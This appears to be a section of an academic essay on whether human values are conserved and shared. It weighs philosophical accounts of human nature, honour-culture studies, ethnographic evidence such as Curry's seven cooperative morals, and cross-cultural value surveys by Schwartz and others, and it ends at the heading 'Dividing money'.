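Ramsey's clusters are patterns in how traits are distributed over lives. He can record a pattern without knowing its cause, and he includes weak links as well as strong ones. Boyd's clusters are the bundles of properties that characterise a kind, and something must hold each bundle together. Both differ from a list of majority traits. Suppose again that 80% of people have each of ten traits, independently of one another. All ten would pass the frequency test because they are typical. Boyd would see no cluster, because nothing keeps the traits together. Ramsey could report ten frequencies but no links among the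 traits, since knowing that someone had one would not help predict the other nine. The phrase "a statistical cluster of conserved dispositions" could thus refer to a list of typical traits, a cluster in Ramsey's sense or a cluster in Boyd's sense, and these would not have the same contents.

The philosopher Richard Samuels builds an account of human nature from Boyd's idea. He identifies human nature with the mechanisms themselves, specifically those responsible for people's psychological development and for the psychological capacities typical of the species. These mechanisms include the process that forms an embryo's neural tube, the systems behind vision and memory, and ways of learning that depend on support from other people. The encyclopedia notes a precedent in David Hume, who thought principles such as sympathy structured the operations of every human mind.

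Samuels could say that Southern and Northern men share the mechanisms for anger, keeping track of their standing and learning from their elders. These mechanisms would belong to human nature, and violence over insults would be one thing they produce in certain surroundings. This explains how people with the same nature can have opposed values, but it doesn't identify those values. Ramsey objects that the account ties human nature to an unsettled debate about what a mechanism is, and he agrees with Machery that a description of what humans are like should not be limited to mechanisms. The second objection is more serious for a definition of values, because someone could know exactly how memory and anger work and still not know whether people want revenge or peace.

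If capitalism is a homeostatic property cluster in Boyd's sense, an honour culture might be one too. Feuds make a reputation for toughness more useful, and men who need that reputation are more willing to feud. But that would make honour cultures a natural kind of society without making their code part of what humans in general value.

### The developmental system

The philosophers of biology Stotz and Griffiths also want to include diversity, but they focus on what produces it. They argue that if a species comes in several forms, or if its members develop differently in different surroundings, those facts are part of its nature, so a trait need not be universal to be part of human nature. In their view, a description of human nature covers how human lives resemble and differ from one another, and the whole developmental system explains these similarities and differences. That system consists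 of genes, chemical and other factors that regulate them, and a "developmental niche" of resources outside the body, including parental care, tools and language.

In *Reconstructing Human Nature*, a 2009 lecture, Griffiths offers a psychological explanation of why people expect a nature to be universal. He thinks most people intuitively believe that some of an animal's traits express an inner nature and the rest come from its environment. They expect the traits that express its nature to be fixed, typical and purposeful. With Machery and Stefan Linquist, he tested this on people without training in biology, using eight descriptions of how birds acquire their songs. The descriptions covered every combination of three facts: whether the song depended on what the bird heard when young, whether all males sang alike, and whether the song had a function. When each participant read all eight, these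 facts accounted for 70% of the variance in how innate they judged the songs to be. Fixity mattered most, typicality slightly less and function very little. When each participant read only one description, the facts accounted for 22% of the variance, which the researchers attributed to differences in what people already believed.

Griffiths argues that the intuitive theory is wrong because the three features often occur without one another. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, so the young do not hear their parents sing. Young males still develop the normal song, partly because females respond to it with wing strokes. The song is typical, but its development depends on the flock. The water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows a protective "helmet" if it or its mother has been exposed to chemical traces of predators. A flea without a helmet isn't defective, because natural selection shaped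 how the flea responds to its surroundings, and the same response produces both forms.

This account is close to Ramsey's, and Stotz and Griffiths regard the two as complementary. Ramsey describes the patterns, while Stotz and Griffiths want to explain them. Ramsey also keeps a person's genes fixed and varies her circumstances, whereas they treat genes and environment more equally. An ant egg removed from its nest would not reveal the ant's true nature, because it would die or develop abnormally. They think the same is true of a human child removed from society.

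Another objection to Stotz and Griffiths's account is that it includes too much. Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer say that it makes human nature an essence "of gigantic proportions" and doubt that scientists could use it. Stotz and Griffiths answer that human development is complicated, so an accurate account of it will be complicated too. Researchers can study one part of the system at a time, just as biologists can study how two proteins interact without studying every protein in the body.

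This seems right as a defence of a research programme, but it changes what "conserved" can mean. The proposal about human values depends on distinguishing biological from cultural inheritance, and in the developmental system both supply what a child needs. For Stotz and Griffiths, a resource belongs to the system if there is an evolutionary explanation of why human development interacts with it. Being raised by adults who enforce some set of rules plausibly meets this test, but being raised in Tennessee by men who admire fighting probably doesn't, except as one of the many local conditions to which children can adapt. Griffiths and Stotz can therefore include the honour code in their description of human diversity, and the upbringing that leads to it in their explanation, without saying that humans in general have the value.

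### Describing the value more generally

Someone who wants a list of shared values can try describing values more generally. Few people think a man should fight anyone who calls him a liar. More people think he should respond in some way. Nearly everyone cares to some extent about what others think of them, so "concern for reputation" might pass a majority test that "violence over insults" fails. The AI researchers Sarma and Hay do something similar when they distinguish values from positions.

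This is a reasonable way to talk about shame, which Machery uses as an example of an evolved trait, but Ramsey points out that it depends on how one groups particular episodes. A student may feel ashamed of missing the honour roll. Ancestral humans had no honour rolls, so natural selection cannot have favoured that specific reaction. Evolution can explain her shame only as part of a larger class that includes other kinds of shame. Ramsey accepts that this class is a natural one, but he asks what justifies the grouping in other cases.

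Griffiths recommends classifying human behaviour as biologists classify bones, by common descent rather than by shape or use. The bone that supports a small tuft of feathers at the front of a bird's wing is homologous to one in a human finger and one that stretches the skin of a bat's wing, meaning that all three descend from the same ancestral bone. This approach could help with cultural differences, where Griffiths thinks researchers have neglected it. A Southerner's anger at an insult and a professor's anger at a hostile review would then be forms of one thing if they descend from the same ancestral emotion, and not merely because the same English word fits both.

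Homology would rule out some arbitrary groupings, but it doesn't show that two people share a value. Griffiths's own material includes the example of insect legs and vertebrate limbs, which develop partly through genetic mechanisms inherited from a common ancestor but are not themselves homologous. Two people might likewise have the same evolved sensitivity to disrespect while one values vengeance and the other restraint.

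The more general description also gives less guidance. A man from an honour culture who is insulted by a drunk in front of his friends will lose their respect if he walks away, while a pacifist from a strict church in the same situation will lose his friends' respect if he doesn't. To follow "protect your reputation", the first man would have to fight and the second would have to leave, so that description can't settle whether insults deserve violence. It does still exclude people who don't care what anyone thinks. "Act on what matters to you" would cover them as well and exclude almost nobody.

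Ramsey observes that true universal generalisations about humans tend to be vague, trivial or lists of alternatives joined by "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem for evolutionary psychologists, who hope to find a shared mental architecture like the body's shared anatomy. It is plausible that all or nearly all people have beliefs, desires and emotions, but less plausible, and more interesting, that their desires and emotions are about the same specific things. Anyone who claims that humans share a value needs the second claim to be true.

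One way to check an abstract value is to ask what it forbids. In a dispute over an insult, "Don't kill someone over words" forbids something that people in honour cultures have done, so it gives guidance, and some of them would reject it for that reason. "Care about your standing" forbids very little, and nearly everyone could accept it. Its wide acceptance isn't evidence that people agree on the rule about killing.

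### One disposition with several outputs

Another way to reclassify the honour code keeps more of its content. Perhaps nearly everyone has a disposition to retaliate when no authority will protect them, and to leave the matter to the police when one will. A man in Oslo and a herder in a lawless valley would then have the same disposition but behave differently because their circumstances differ. This disposition is much more specific than "care about your reputation" because it includes both a response and the conditions for it.

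Tooby and Cosmides illustrated this kind of explanation in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) by imagining every person on Earth replaced with an identical jukebox that chose its songs by place and date. All the jukeboxes in Rio would play one song and all those in Beijing another. An observer might conclude that the machines were learning from their neighbours, though none of them was. Tooby and Cosmides called cultural differences that arise this way evoked culture. Transmitted culture consists of ideas and habits that people acquire from one another, as when a child learns a prayer. Real customs can involve both evoked and transmitted culture.

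The water flea is a biological example of the jukebox. The anthropologist Elizabeth Cashdan applies the same idea to humans. In a passage that Ramsey quotes, she argues that the patterned response to circumstances "is the universal we must understand". Her model is the norm of reaction, which describes how the trait produced by a given set of genes varies with the environment.

Norms of reaction also reveal the conditional reading's assumption that people respond to the same circumstances in roughly the same way. Researchers who counted the abdominal bristles of fruit flies raised at different temperatures found that higher temperatures increased the number in flies with some sets of genes and reduced it in flies with others. If the two groups were the same size, the average might not change, even though temperature affected every fly. Similarly, if lawlessness made some people more violent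 and others more timid, there would be no single disposition that everyone shared. Tooby and Cosmides would expect uniformity here, but natural selection can also maintain several types, as it does among the males of *Paracerceis sculpta*. Griffiths notes that it often does so when the best strategy depends on what others do.

Most people in Norway have never lived without police, so nobody can observe directly whether they share the herder's disposition to retaliate. A defender of the conditional reading therefore needs to specify in advance which circumstances trigger retaliation, then check whether the value is present in societies with those circumstances and absent in societies without them.

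A researcher can easily lose this discipline by adding conditions after looking at the cases. Suppose she claims that people retaliate against theft where no authority punishes it, and then finds a community of foragers with no police and no feuds. She might add that people must also own something worth stealing. Then she finds herders who settle disputes through respected elders, and adds that there must be no mediators either. Each amendment may be sensible, but if she keeps going this way, she ends up with "people retaliate in places where they retaliate", which no society could refute. This is the trade-off that Stotz and Griffiths described, in which the link becomes more robust as it covers fewer lives. An amendment is useful only if it also holds in societies she had not examined when she made it.

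The South is a difficult case for the evoked reading. In an experiment that Nisbett and Cohen describe, an actor bumped into white male students in a corridor at the University of Michigan and swore at them. Students from the South tended to become angrier than students from the North, and their levels of cortisol (associated with stress) and testosterone (associated with aggression) rose more. Yet they were living in a northern college town with a working police force, and few can have grown up guarding herds. Nisbett and Cohen concluded that the code had outlasted the conditions that produced it because Southerners kept teaching it to their children and expecting it of one another.

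A defender of the evoked reading could answer that childhood conditions set the response for life. That would explain why the students brought it to Michigan, but most Southern towns had police when the students were children, too. The disposition might instead respond to signals from parents. Rat mothers differ in how much they lick their pups, and this affects the pups' later reactions to stress. Griffiths thinks it plausible that in the wild a mother's behaviour reflects her own stress and so prepares her pups for the conditions they are likely to face. If human parents did something similar, a response to danger could persist for a generation or more after the danger had passed. But this is speculative for honour cultures, and parental influence would make the code partly transmitted.

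A better answer is that other people's expectations are also a circumstance. Where everyone assumes that a man who ignores an insult can be pushed around, ignoring insults is risky even if the police are excellent. If this is right, Northerners who settle in the South should become quicker to retaliate as they discover the risk of not retaliating, and Southerners who settle in the North should become slower. If Southerners in the North stay the same for decades and raise their children the same way, transmission is the better explanation.

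Linquist has compared evolutionary psychologists' explanations of honour cultures with hypotheses about cultural evolution, which concern how customs spread and change as people learn from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolutionary psychology reports that the cultural hypotheses appear to explain more. This weakens the claim that a code of honour is a direct output of a shared disposition to retaliate, although people still need the biological capacity to learn such a code.

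One could still defend the claim by proposing a different disposition, "adopt the values of the people who raise you". Nearly everyone probably has something like it, and every transmitted value would then count as the output of a shared mechanism. But from this disposition we could predict only that a society's values will resemble the previous generation's. The herders' code would qualify, as would the pacifists' code and any other that parents passed on. A conditional disposition adds to a list of human values only when its trigger is something other than the value itself, such as the absence of police, so that someone who knew the trigger could predict the value without asking people what they believe.

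## Evidence from ethnographic records

An ethnography is a written description of a society, usually by someone who lived there and learned the language. For many small societies it is the best evidence, because pollsters rarely reach them and some have changed a great deal since an anthropologist visited. Ethnographies can therefore test the claim that a value occurs in every society. They are much less useful for showing whether most people in a society hold it, because an ethnographer typically reports what "the Tikopia" think, not how many of them think it.

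### Brown's list

The anthropologist Donald Brown made the best-known attempt to collect what these descriptions have in common. He compiled his list in 1989 and published it in *Human Universals* (1991). In *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (2004), he refers to hundreds of universals, which he defines as features of culture, society, language, behaviour and mind that occur among all known peoples, "so far as the record has been examined".

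Steven Pinker reprinted *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals* in *The Blank Slate* (2002). According to the note at the head of the list, it consists mainly of "surface" universals, meaning behaviour and speech that ethnographers had remarked on. It omits traits found in most but not all cultures. It also omits conditional universals of the form "if a culture has trait A, it always has trait B", so a tendency to retaliate wherever there are no police would be missing even if it had no exceptions.

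Few of the entries are values. The first eighteen in alphabetical order include antonyms, baby talk and false beliefs. Of these, affection and attachment come closest to values, but they are feelings, and the list doesn't show what people think of them. Many later entries are practices, such as cooking, divination and interpreting dreams. Others, such as envy and sexual violence, occur everywhere whether or not people approve of them. "Generosity admired" is one of the few entries that record an evaluation.

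Brown claimed that some moral notions occur in every society, including reciprocity, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. But Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse point out in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) that he gave no data for these claims, and they recommend treating them as hypotheses.

In *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, an essay published by Literary Universals in 2017, Brown says that primatologists have listed more than 100 behaviours that all carefully studied chimpanzee populations share. They treat behaviours that only some populations show as possibly cultural. But Heyes's account of imitation suggests that a behaviour all humans share may also be cultural.

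### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry and his colleagues began with a theory instead of a list. They propose that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. They distinguish these problems using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do.

Helping relatives spreads the genes one shares with them. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face a coordination problem, because both gain if they keep to the same side, whichever side that is. Trading favours is riskier, because whoever receives help first may never return it. Two families who want the same field can avoid a damaging fight by showing their strength and letting the weaker side defer, by splitting the field, or by leaving it with whoever had it first. The theory derives seven behaviours from such cases, since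 a contest of strength calls for both bravery and deference. It predicts that people in all cultures will judge each of the seven morally good.

To test this, Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies in which professional indexers have labelled the paragraphs by subject. They studied 60 societies that the archive's compilers had chosen as a stratified random sample from six regions, including the Maasai, the Hopi, Highland Scots and Koreans. The archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable material on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year. They searched by label and keyword and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009.

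Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Calling a behaviour a duty or a virtue counted as good, and so did calling its opposite shameful. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. Agreement was moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For dividing disputed resources, kappa was only 0.14, because the third coder had counted every kind of sharing. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed. They ended up with 962 judgements, and 961 of them were that the behaviour was good.

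| Behaviour | Paragraphs that present it as good | Societies with such a paragraph | Societies without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 47 | 13 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 16 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 | 17 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 28 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 25 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 51 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 6 |

The only exception comes from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer wrote that people admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk treat respect for property as good, so no society in the sample opposed any of the seven behaviors overall.

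This is the best ethnographic evidence that some values are near-universal, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that moral codes vary without limit. But 961 out of 962 is less decisive than it sounds, because coders were told to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and those are the ethnographer's English phrases, which already sound like praise. The evidence is also much stronger for some behaviours than for others. If one society in ten condemned dividing disputed resources, a random sample of nine societies would include none of them 39% of the time (0.9⁹). For property, with 54 societies, the equivalent chance would be about 0.3%.

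The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a published comment on the study, asks what would falsify the theory. Curry and colleagues allow that people may judge a cooperative behaviour bad when it interferes with some larger cooperation, and they explain the Chuuk case as one value overriding another. They reply to Bloom that they looked for societies that condemned cooperative behaviours and found none. That is a fair answer for the 60 societies, but if they had found such cases, the same allowance could have explained many of them away.

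### Counting words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to the rest of the archive by counting words by computer. They listed words for each of the seven kinds of morality, asked colleagues for more, and expanded the lists with a database of related words. The family list includes "clan" and "nanna", but also "paternoster", a name for the Lord's Prayer. They then counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs labelled as being about ethics, from 256 societies, and used the earlier hand-coding to estimate from the counts where each kind of morality was present. On these estimates, group loyalty is present in 90% of the societies, deference in 84%, family values in 80% and fairness in 47%. Differences between regions, and between farmers, herders and foragers, were small.

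These percentages are too high, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. Their method finds fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while human readers had found it in 15%. Human readers had marked 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs available for comparison as approving of helping family. The computer flagged 579, including only 110 of those 138. It classified about 80% of the paragraphs correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have classified 94% correctly, because so few paragraphs contain the value.

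Alfano and colleagues argue that because the words are about as frequent in the new societies as in the old ones, the error and the true prevalence of the values are probably similar too. This is a reasonable guess, and they suggest checking it by hand-coding the new societies. More fundamentally, a word count cannot distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". The 2024 study is therefore some evidence that these topics come up in more societies, but it doesn't repeat the 2019 test of whether people judge the behaviours good.

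When the researchers read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting or idealize brave, aggressive masculinity, and that their heroes are healers. Another reported that Pashtun adults encourage children to steal from other houses as a mark of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues think these cases point to competition between the seven values. That explanation fits the Pashtun, who seem to admire daring more than they mind the theft, but it fits the !Kung less well because the passage mentions no competing value that fighting would violate. The !Kung might still admire courage in a hunter, so the passage doesn't show that they think bravery is bad.

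Alfano and colleagues hoped that newer language models, which take context into account, would do better than word counts. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared models' predictions with human annotations of texts from the same archive and found that the models had difficulty with the task, so newer models may not solve the problem.

### Shared histories and missing records

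Societies borrow customs from their neighbours and inherit them from common ancestors, so 60 societies provide fewer than 60 independent pieces of evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. The 2019 sample includes the Hausa, Kanuri, Kurds, Libyan Bedouin, Somali and Wolof, who are all mostly Muslim. If all six teach children to honour their parents, Islam may explain this as well as any evolved disposition does.

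The compilers chose the 60 societies partly to reduce the problem of shared history, though Curry and colleagues say that it remains to some extent. Suppose that one society in ten condemned some value and that every society's record mentioned it. A sample of 60 independent societies would have a 0.2% chance of including no case of condemnation. If shared history made the 60 equivalent to only 15 independent societies, the chance would be 21%. The larger study lacks this protection because it includes every society in the archive that has suitable paragraphs, even close neighbours.

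Ethnographers also choose what to write down. One reported that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt and hate to accept a favour without making some return, while another reported that they give help freely and have no idea of a moral obligation to reciprocate. The second recalled a Navajo man who thanked him for a favour by telling him he could do it again some day. A coder with only one of these books would get a clear answer about whether the Navajo feel obliged to reciprocate, but the answer would depend on the book.

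Of the 420 combinations of society and behaviour in the 2019 study, 156 (37%) have no evidence. The Somali have evidence for only one of the seven behaviours, which can hardly be a true picture of Somali morality. Curry and colleagues found evidence for more of the behaviours in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43), and they conclude that many of the gaps reflect thin records. They are probably right, but a gap can't count as confirmation. For most of the seven behaviours, the sample supports the claim that no known society condemns the behaviour, but not the stronger claim that every society approves of it.

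Gaps in ethnographic records may not be random. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, lists systematically missing data among the biases of research that relies on coded ethnographies, along with unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. An ethnographer might describe an elaborate rule for dividing a whale but never mention that mothers love their children, because readers would assume it. Some of the most widespread values might then be the least documented.

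Coders also record only what they look for. Bloom points out that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead, and doubts that cooperation explains why. Curry and colleagues reply that cooperation may explain a good deal of sexual morality, since marriage, for example, is partly a way of cooperating to raise children. They also came across honesty, hospitality, hard work and chastity, but didn't score them. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theories of this kind cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies, and tries to derive the categories from the texts instead. The seven well-supported categories could therefore be a small part of what a definition of human values should include.

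This evidence also doesn't show that biological inheritance conserved the values, as the proposal requires. The theory doesn't include that claim. Alfano and colleagues compare local moral codes to eating utensils, which come in many kinds but do the same job. People who face the same problem may arrive at similar solutions through evolution, invention or copying others.

### Which group, and at whose expense

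A society's approval of a value doesn't show how much weight it gives that value against others. Curry and colleagues found 18 further passages in which two of the seven values conflict, including nine in which family conflicts with group. They had the impression that family came first in some societies and the group in others, but their method couldn't measure this. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the study, gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right, even against his father. A coder would have to record both as approving of loyalty to family.

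Some of the categories hide disagreement, as abstract descriptions of honour do. "Reciprocity" covers both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that demands vengeance and one that demands forgiveness can both count as evidence for it. "Respect for property" was almost universal, but Curry and colleagues note that societies varied in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. According to Otto's *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, societies also differ greatly in how they make people cooperate.

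Approval also leaves open who is owed the behaviour, and "help your group" is the clearest example. Suppose two villages share a river, and in a dry year the upstream village digs a channel that takes most of the water. People in both villages admire anyone who stands by their neighbours, and under the 2019 codebook, going to war to defend one's group counts as helping it. The man who guards the channel at night is therefore helping his group, and so is the man who comes to break it. A woman who was born downstream and married upstream belongs to both groups, and the value doesn't settle whom she should help. The villages agree completely about helping one's group, and this makes their quarrel worse, because each would have an easier time if the other cared less about its own people.

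On Curry's theory, people should prefer the larger form of cooperation, here sharing the water. But the villagers will see sharing as the larger form only if they think of the whole valley as their group, and loyalty tends to weaken with distance. In earlier research that Curry and colleagues cite, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, and loyalty to the wider society in 60 of 84. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, looked for a similar local bias in how people judge wrongdoing.

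## Evidence from surveys and experiments across societies

Fessler and colleagues found the local bias they had expected in five small-scale and two large-scale societies, where adults tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. Ethnographic archives could hardly have shown this, because the test requires telling people in each place the same story and changing one detail. Psychologists and economists have now asked standard questions of people in most large countries and a few dozen small societies. Because individuals answer them, the results can also show how many people hold a value, which ethnographers seldom report.

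People who summarise this research often confuse three claims: that values are related to one another in the same way everywhere, that different countries have similar average priorities, and that most individuals have the same priorities. The evidence for the third is much weaker than for the other two.

### How values are related to one another

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994) distinguishes ten types of value by the goal behind each and arranges them in a circle. People can pursue neighbouring values, such as hedonism (pleasure) and stimulation (excitement and novelty), through the same action, such as a weekend of surfing. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when someone who leaves a steady job to travel gains stimulation but gives up some security. Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel,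 on which each colour shades into the next, and he later divided it into 19 narrower values.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the circle on 53,472 people who answered in 32 languages. Respondents read 57 sentences, each describing what a person finds important, and rated how much that person was like them. For each cultural group, the researchers used multidimensional scaling to place the 19 values on a flat map, where two values were close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. They then rotated each group's map to fit a common one and measured how well the two matched. On the map for all groups together, the values came in exactly the order the theory predicts.

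Some of that order probably comes from the meaning of the words. Two of the 19 values are the freedom to develop one's own ideas and the freedom to decide one's own actions, and anyone who understands both will tend to rate them alike. Meaning explains less about why stimulation lies opposite security, but any creature with limited time, whatever its ancestry, would have trouble seeking adventure and avoiding risk at once.

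The circle also depends on people disagreeing, because if everyone gave the same ratings, there would be no correlations from which to draw it. The theory fits both a Swede who values adventure most and a Swede who values safety most, and it would also fit a country made up almost entirely of either type. A shared structure therefore shows that people face similar trade-offs, even if they settle them differently.

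Supporters of moral foundations theory similarly hold that evolution prepared people to care about several distinct moral concerns. An earlier version of the theory listed five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari and colleagues revised the theory's questionnaire using data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality and proportionality. If two sisters inherit a bakery and one does most of the baking, equality favours halving the profits and proportionality favours giving that sister more. The researchers tested the new questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 populations. They could distinguish the six concerns, but what each concern correlated with varied from place to place. The change from five concerns to six suggests that a list of universal concerns depends partly on which questions researchers ask.

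### Average rankings

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked whether countries also agree on which values matter most. Respondents rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi averaged the ratings within each of the ten value types. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, as well as samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54.

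| Value | Goal | Rank, national samples | Rank, teachers | Rank, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | 5 | 5 | 6 |
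| Achievement | Success by social standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Control over people and resources | 10 | 10 | 10 |

They then correlated each nation's ten averages with those of the other nations. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical pattern. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. This is strong evidence that average priorities are similar in much of the world, but groups with highly correlated averages can still differ on individual values. The teachers' averages correlated 0.93 with the students', yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values.

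Africa is the main exception to the general ranking. All the samples of black African teachers and students rated conformity highest and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Students from Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first. The African nations' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (averaging 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students) than with the general ranking (0.80 and 0.73), so they seem to share a different ranking. The only African sample among the 13 national ones, employed white people in Midrand, South Africa, fitted the general pattern better than any other (0.97).

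Poor measurement may account for part of the exception. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not distinguish several of the ten types from one another. Rating abstract words on a nine-point scale is an odd task, especially for people with little schooling. In *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues gave 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14 a less abstract questionnaire, and the relations among their values did resemble the circle. This removes one doubt about the structure but doesn't show that Ugandans rank the values as other people do.

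People might also give high ratings to values they profess but don't hold. Schwartz and Bardi answer that the ratings are related to behaviour, including voting and choice of occupation, in countries as different as Brazil and China. This shows that people who differ in how much they care about power tend to act differently, but not that the average ratings are accurate. If everyone took two points off their true rating for power, the differences between people would stay the same, and so would the link with behaviour. Power's last place may therefore reflect which motives people endorse more than which motives they have. That suits a definition of values, since values need endorsement, but it doesn't settle which dispositions underlie them.

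Like other very general descriptions of values, the ranking gives little guidance in particular cases. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) recommends Schwartz's theory as a starting point for AI systems, but gives the example of two people who both appeal to the good of the community, one to defend a polluting factory that provides jobs and the other to oppose it.

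### What individuals put first

A country's average ranking of values may not match the ranking of anyone who lives there. In an imaginary country of 100 people, everyone is fairly benevolent, but 60 people value independence highly and 40 value safety highly. Benevolence could then rank first on average even though nobody ranks it first.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
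| 60 people rate it | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 40 people rate it | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The country's average ratings fall in the same order as in Schwartz and Bardi's national samples, with benevolence first, but nobody in the country puts benevolence first. Its averages would correlate perfectly with those of a second country with the same 60 to 40 split. The people also fit Schwartz's circular model of values, because those who rate self-direction highly rate security low. So societies can share a value structure and an average ranking even when the individuals within them have sharply opposed priorities.

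All 100 people in the invented country nevertheless value benevolence. The proposal requires evidence that most individuals hold a value, which neither the circle nor an average ranking can provide. People need to rank their values alike only if the definition is also supposed to settle conflicts between values. In the invented country, it could settle a conflict between freedom and safety only by adopting the priorities of the 60.

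*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) provides the evidence closest to what the proposal needs. It combines three large datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples in 19 European countries, and representative samples in 62 countries from the World Values Survey. For each value, it compares the variation between countries with the variation among people in the same country. A standard measure of this is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between countries. It would be 0 if every country had the same average and 1 if everyone within each country agreed but countries differed.

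They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity seemed to vary between countries while being agreed on within them, which fits the African results. People widely agreed that values related to autonomy, competence and relationships with others were important. This is good evidence for the proposal, at least for values described this broadly.

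Small differences between countries don't show that people agree with one another. If 10% of the variation in some value lay between countries, two people from the same country would, on average, differ almost as much as two people chosen from anywhere (their expected squared difference would be 90% as large). This would refute the idea that people in a country think alike because of their culture, but it wouldn't show whether they disagreed slightly or bitterly. Careless answers also count as variation within a country, so the 10% figure would tend to understate the share of real variation that lies between countries.

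### Questions about divorce and obedience

Almost everyone can approve of autonomy, but people disagree about what it permits. The World Values Survey includes more concrete questions, such as whether divorce or abortion is ever justifiable. Jackson and Medvedev (*Worldwide divergence of values*, 2024) analysed answers to 40 of its questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average for each question, and measured the spread of those averages in each round of the survey. The spread increased for 27 of the 40 questions.

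Differences between countries grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The standard deviation of the national averages rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first survey and the latest round, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Average approval of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

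Across all 40 questions the increase was modest, about 0.004 per round on the 0 to 1 scale, and it has slowed. The questions also don't represent everything people value. So this study does not contradict Schwartz and Bardi. People in Australia and Pakistan could both rank benevolence near the top while they increasingly disagree about whether kindness to a daughter includes letting her divorce.

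Forty years is far too short for evolution to have changed the dispositions involved, so people's values must have changed through learning, through dispositions that respond to new circumstances, or both. Wealth may be one such circumstance, since rich countries tend to have similar values and some political scientists have long argued that prosperity makes people more tolerant. Jackson and Medvedev test this idea by comparing Canada and Hong Kong. Income per person in both places rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Over roughly that time, average approval of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

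A defender of a conditional disposition could argue that wealth changed values in the same direction in Hong Kong and Canada, but its effect would then have to vary with something else, possibly a local tradition. Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997 also complicates the comparison. On another question, the two places converged: the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

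Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries whose citizens disagree more with one another, such as India and South Africa, tend to have averages closer to the world average. A country can look typical because its citizens' opposing views cancel out.

### Dividing money

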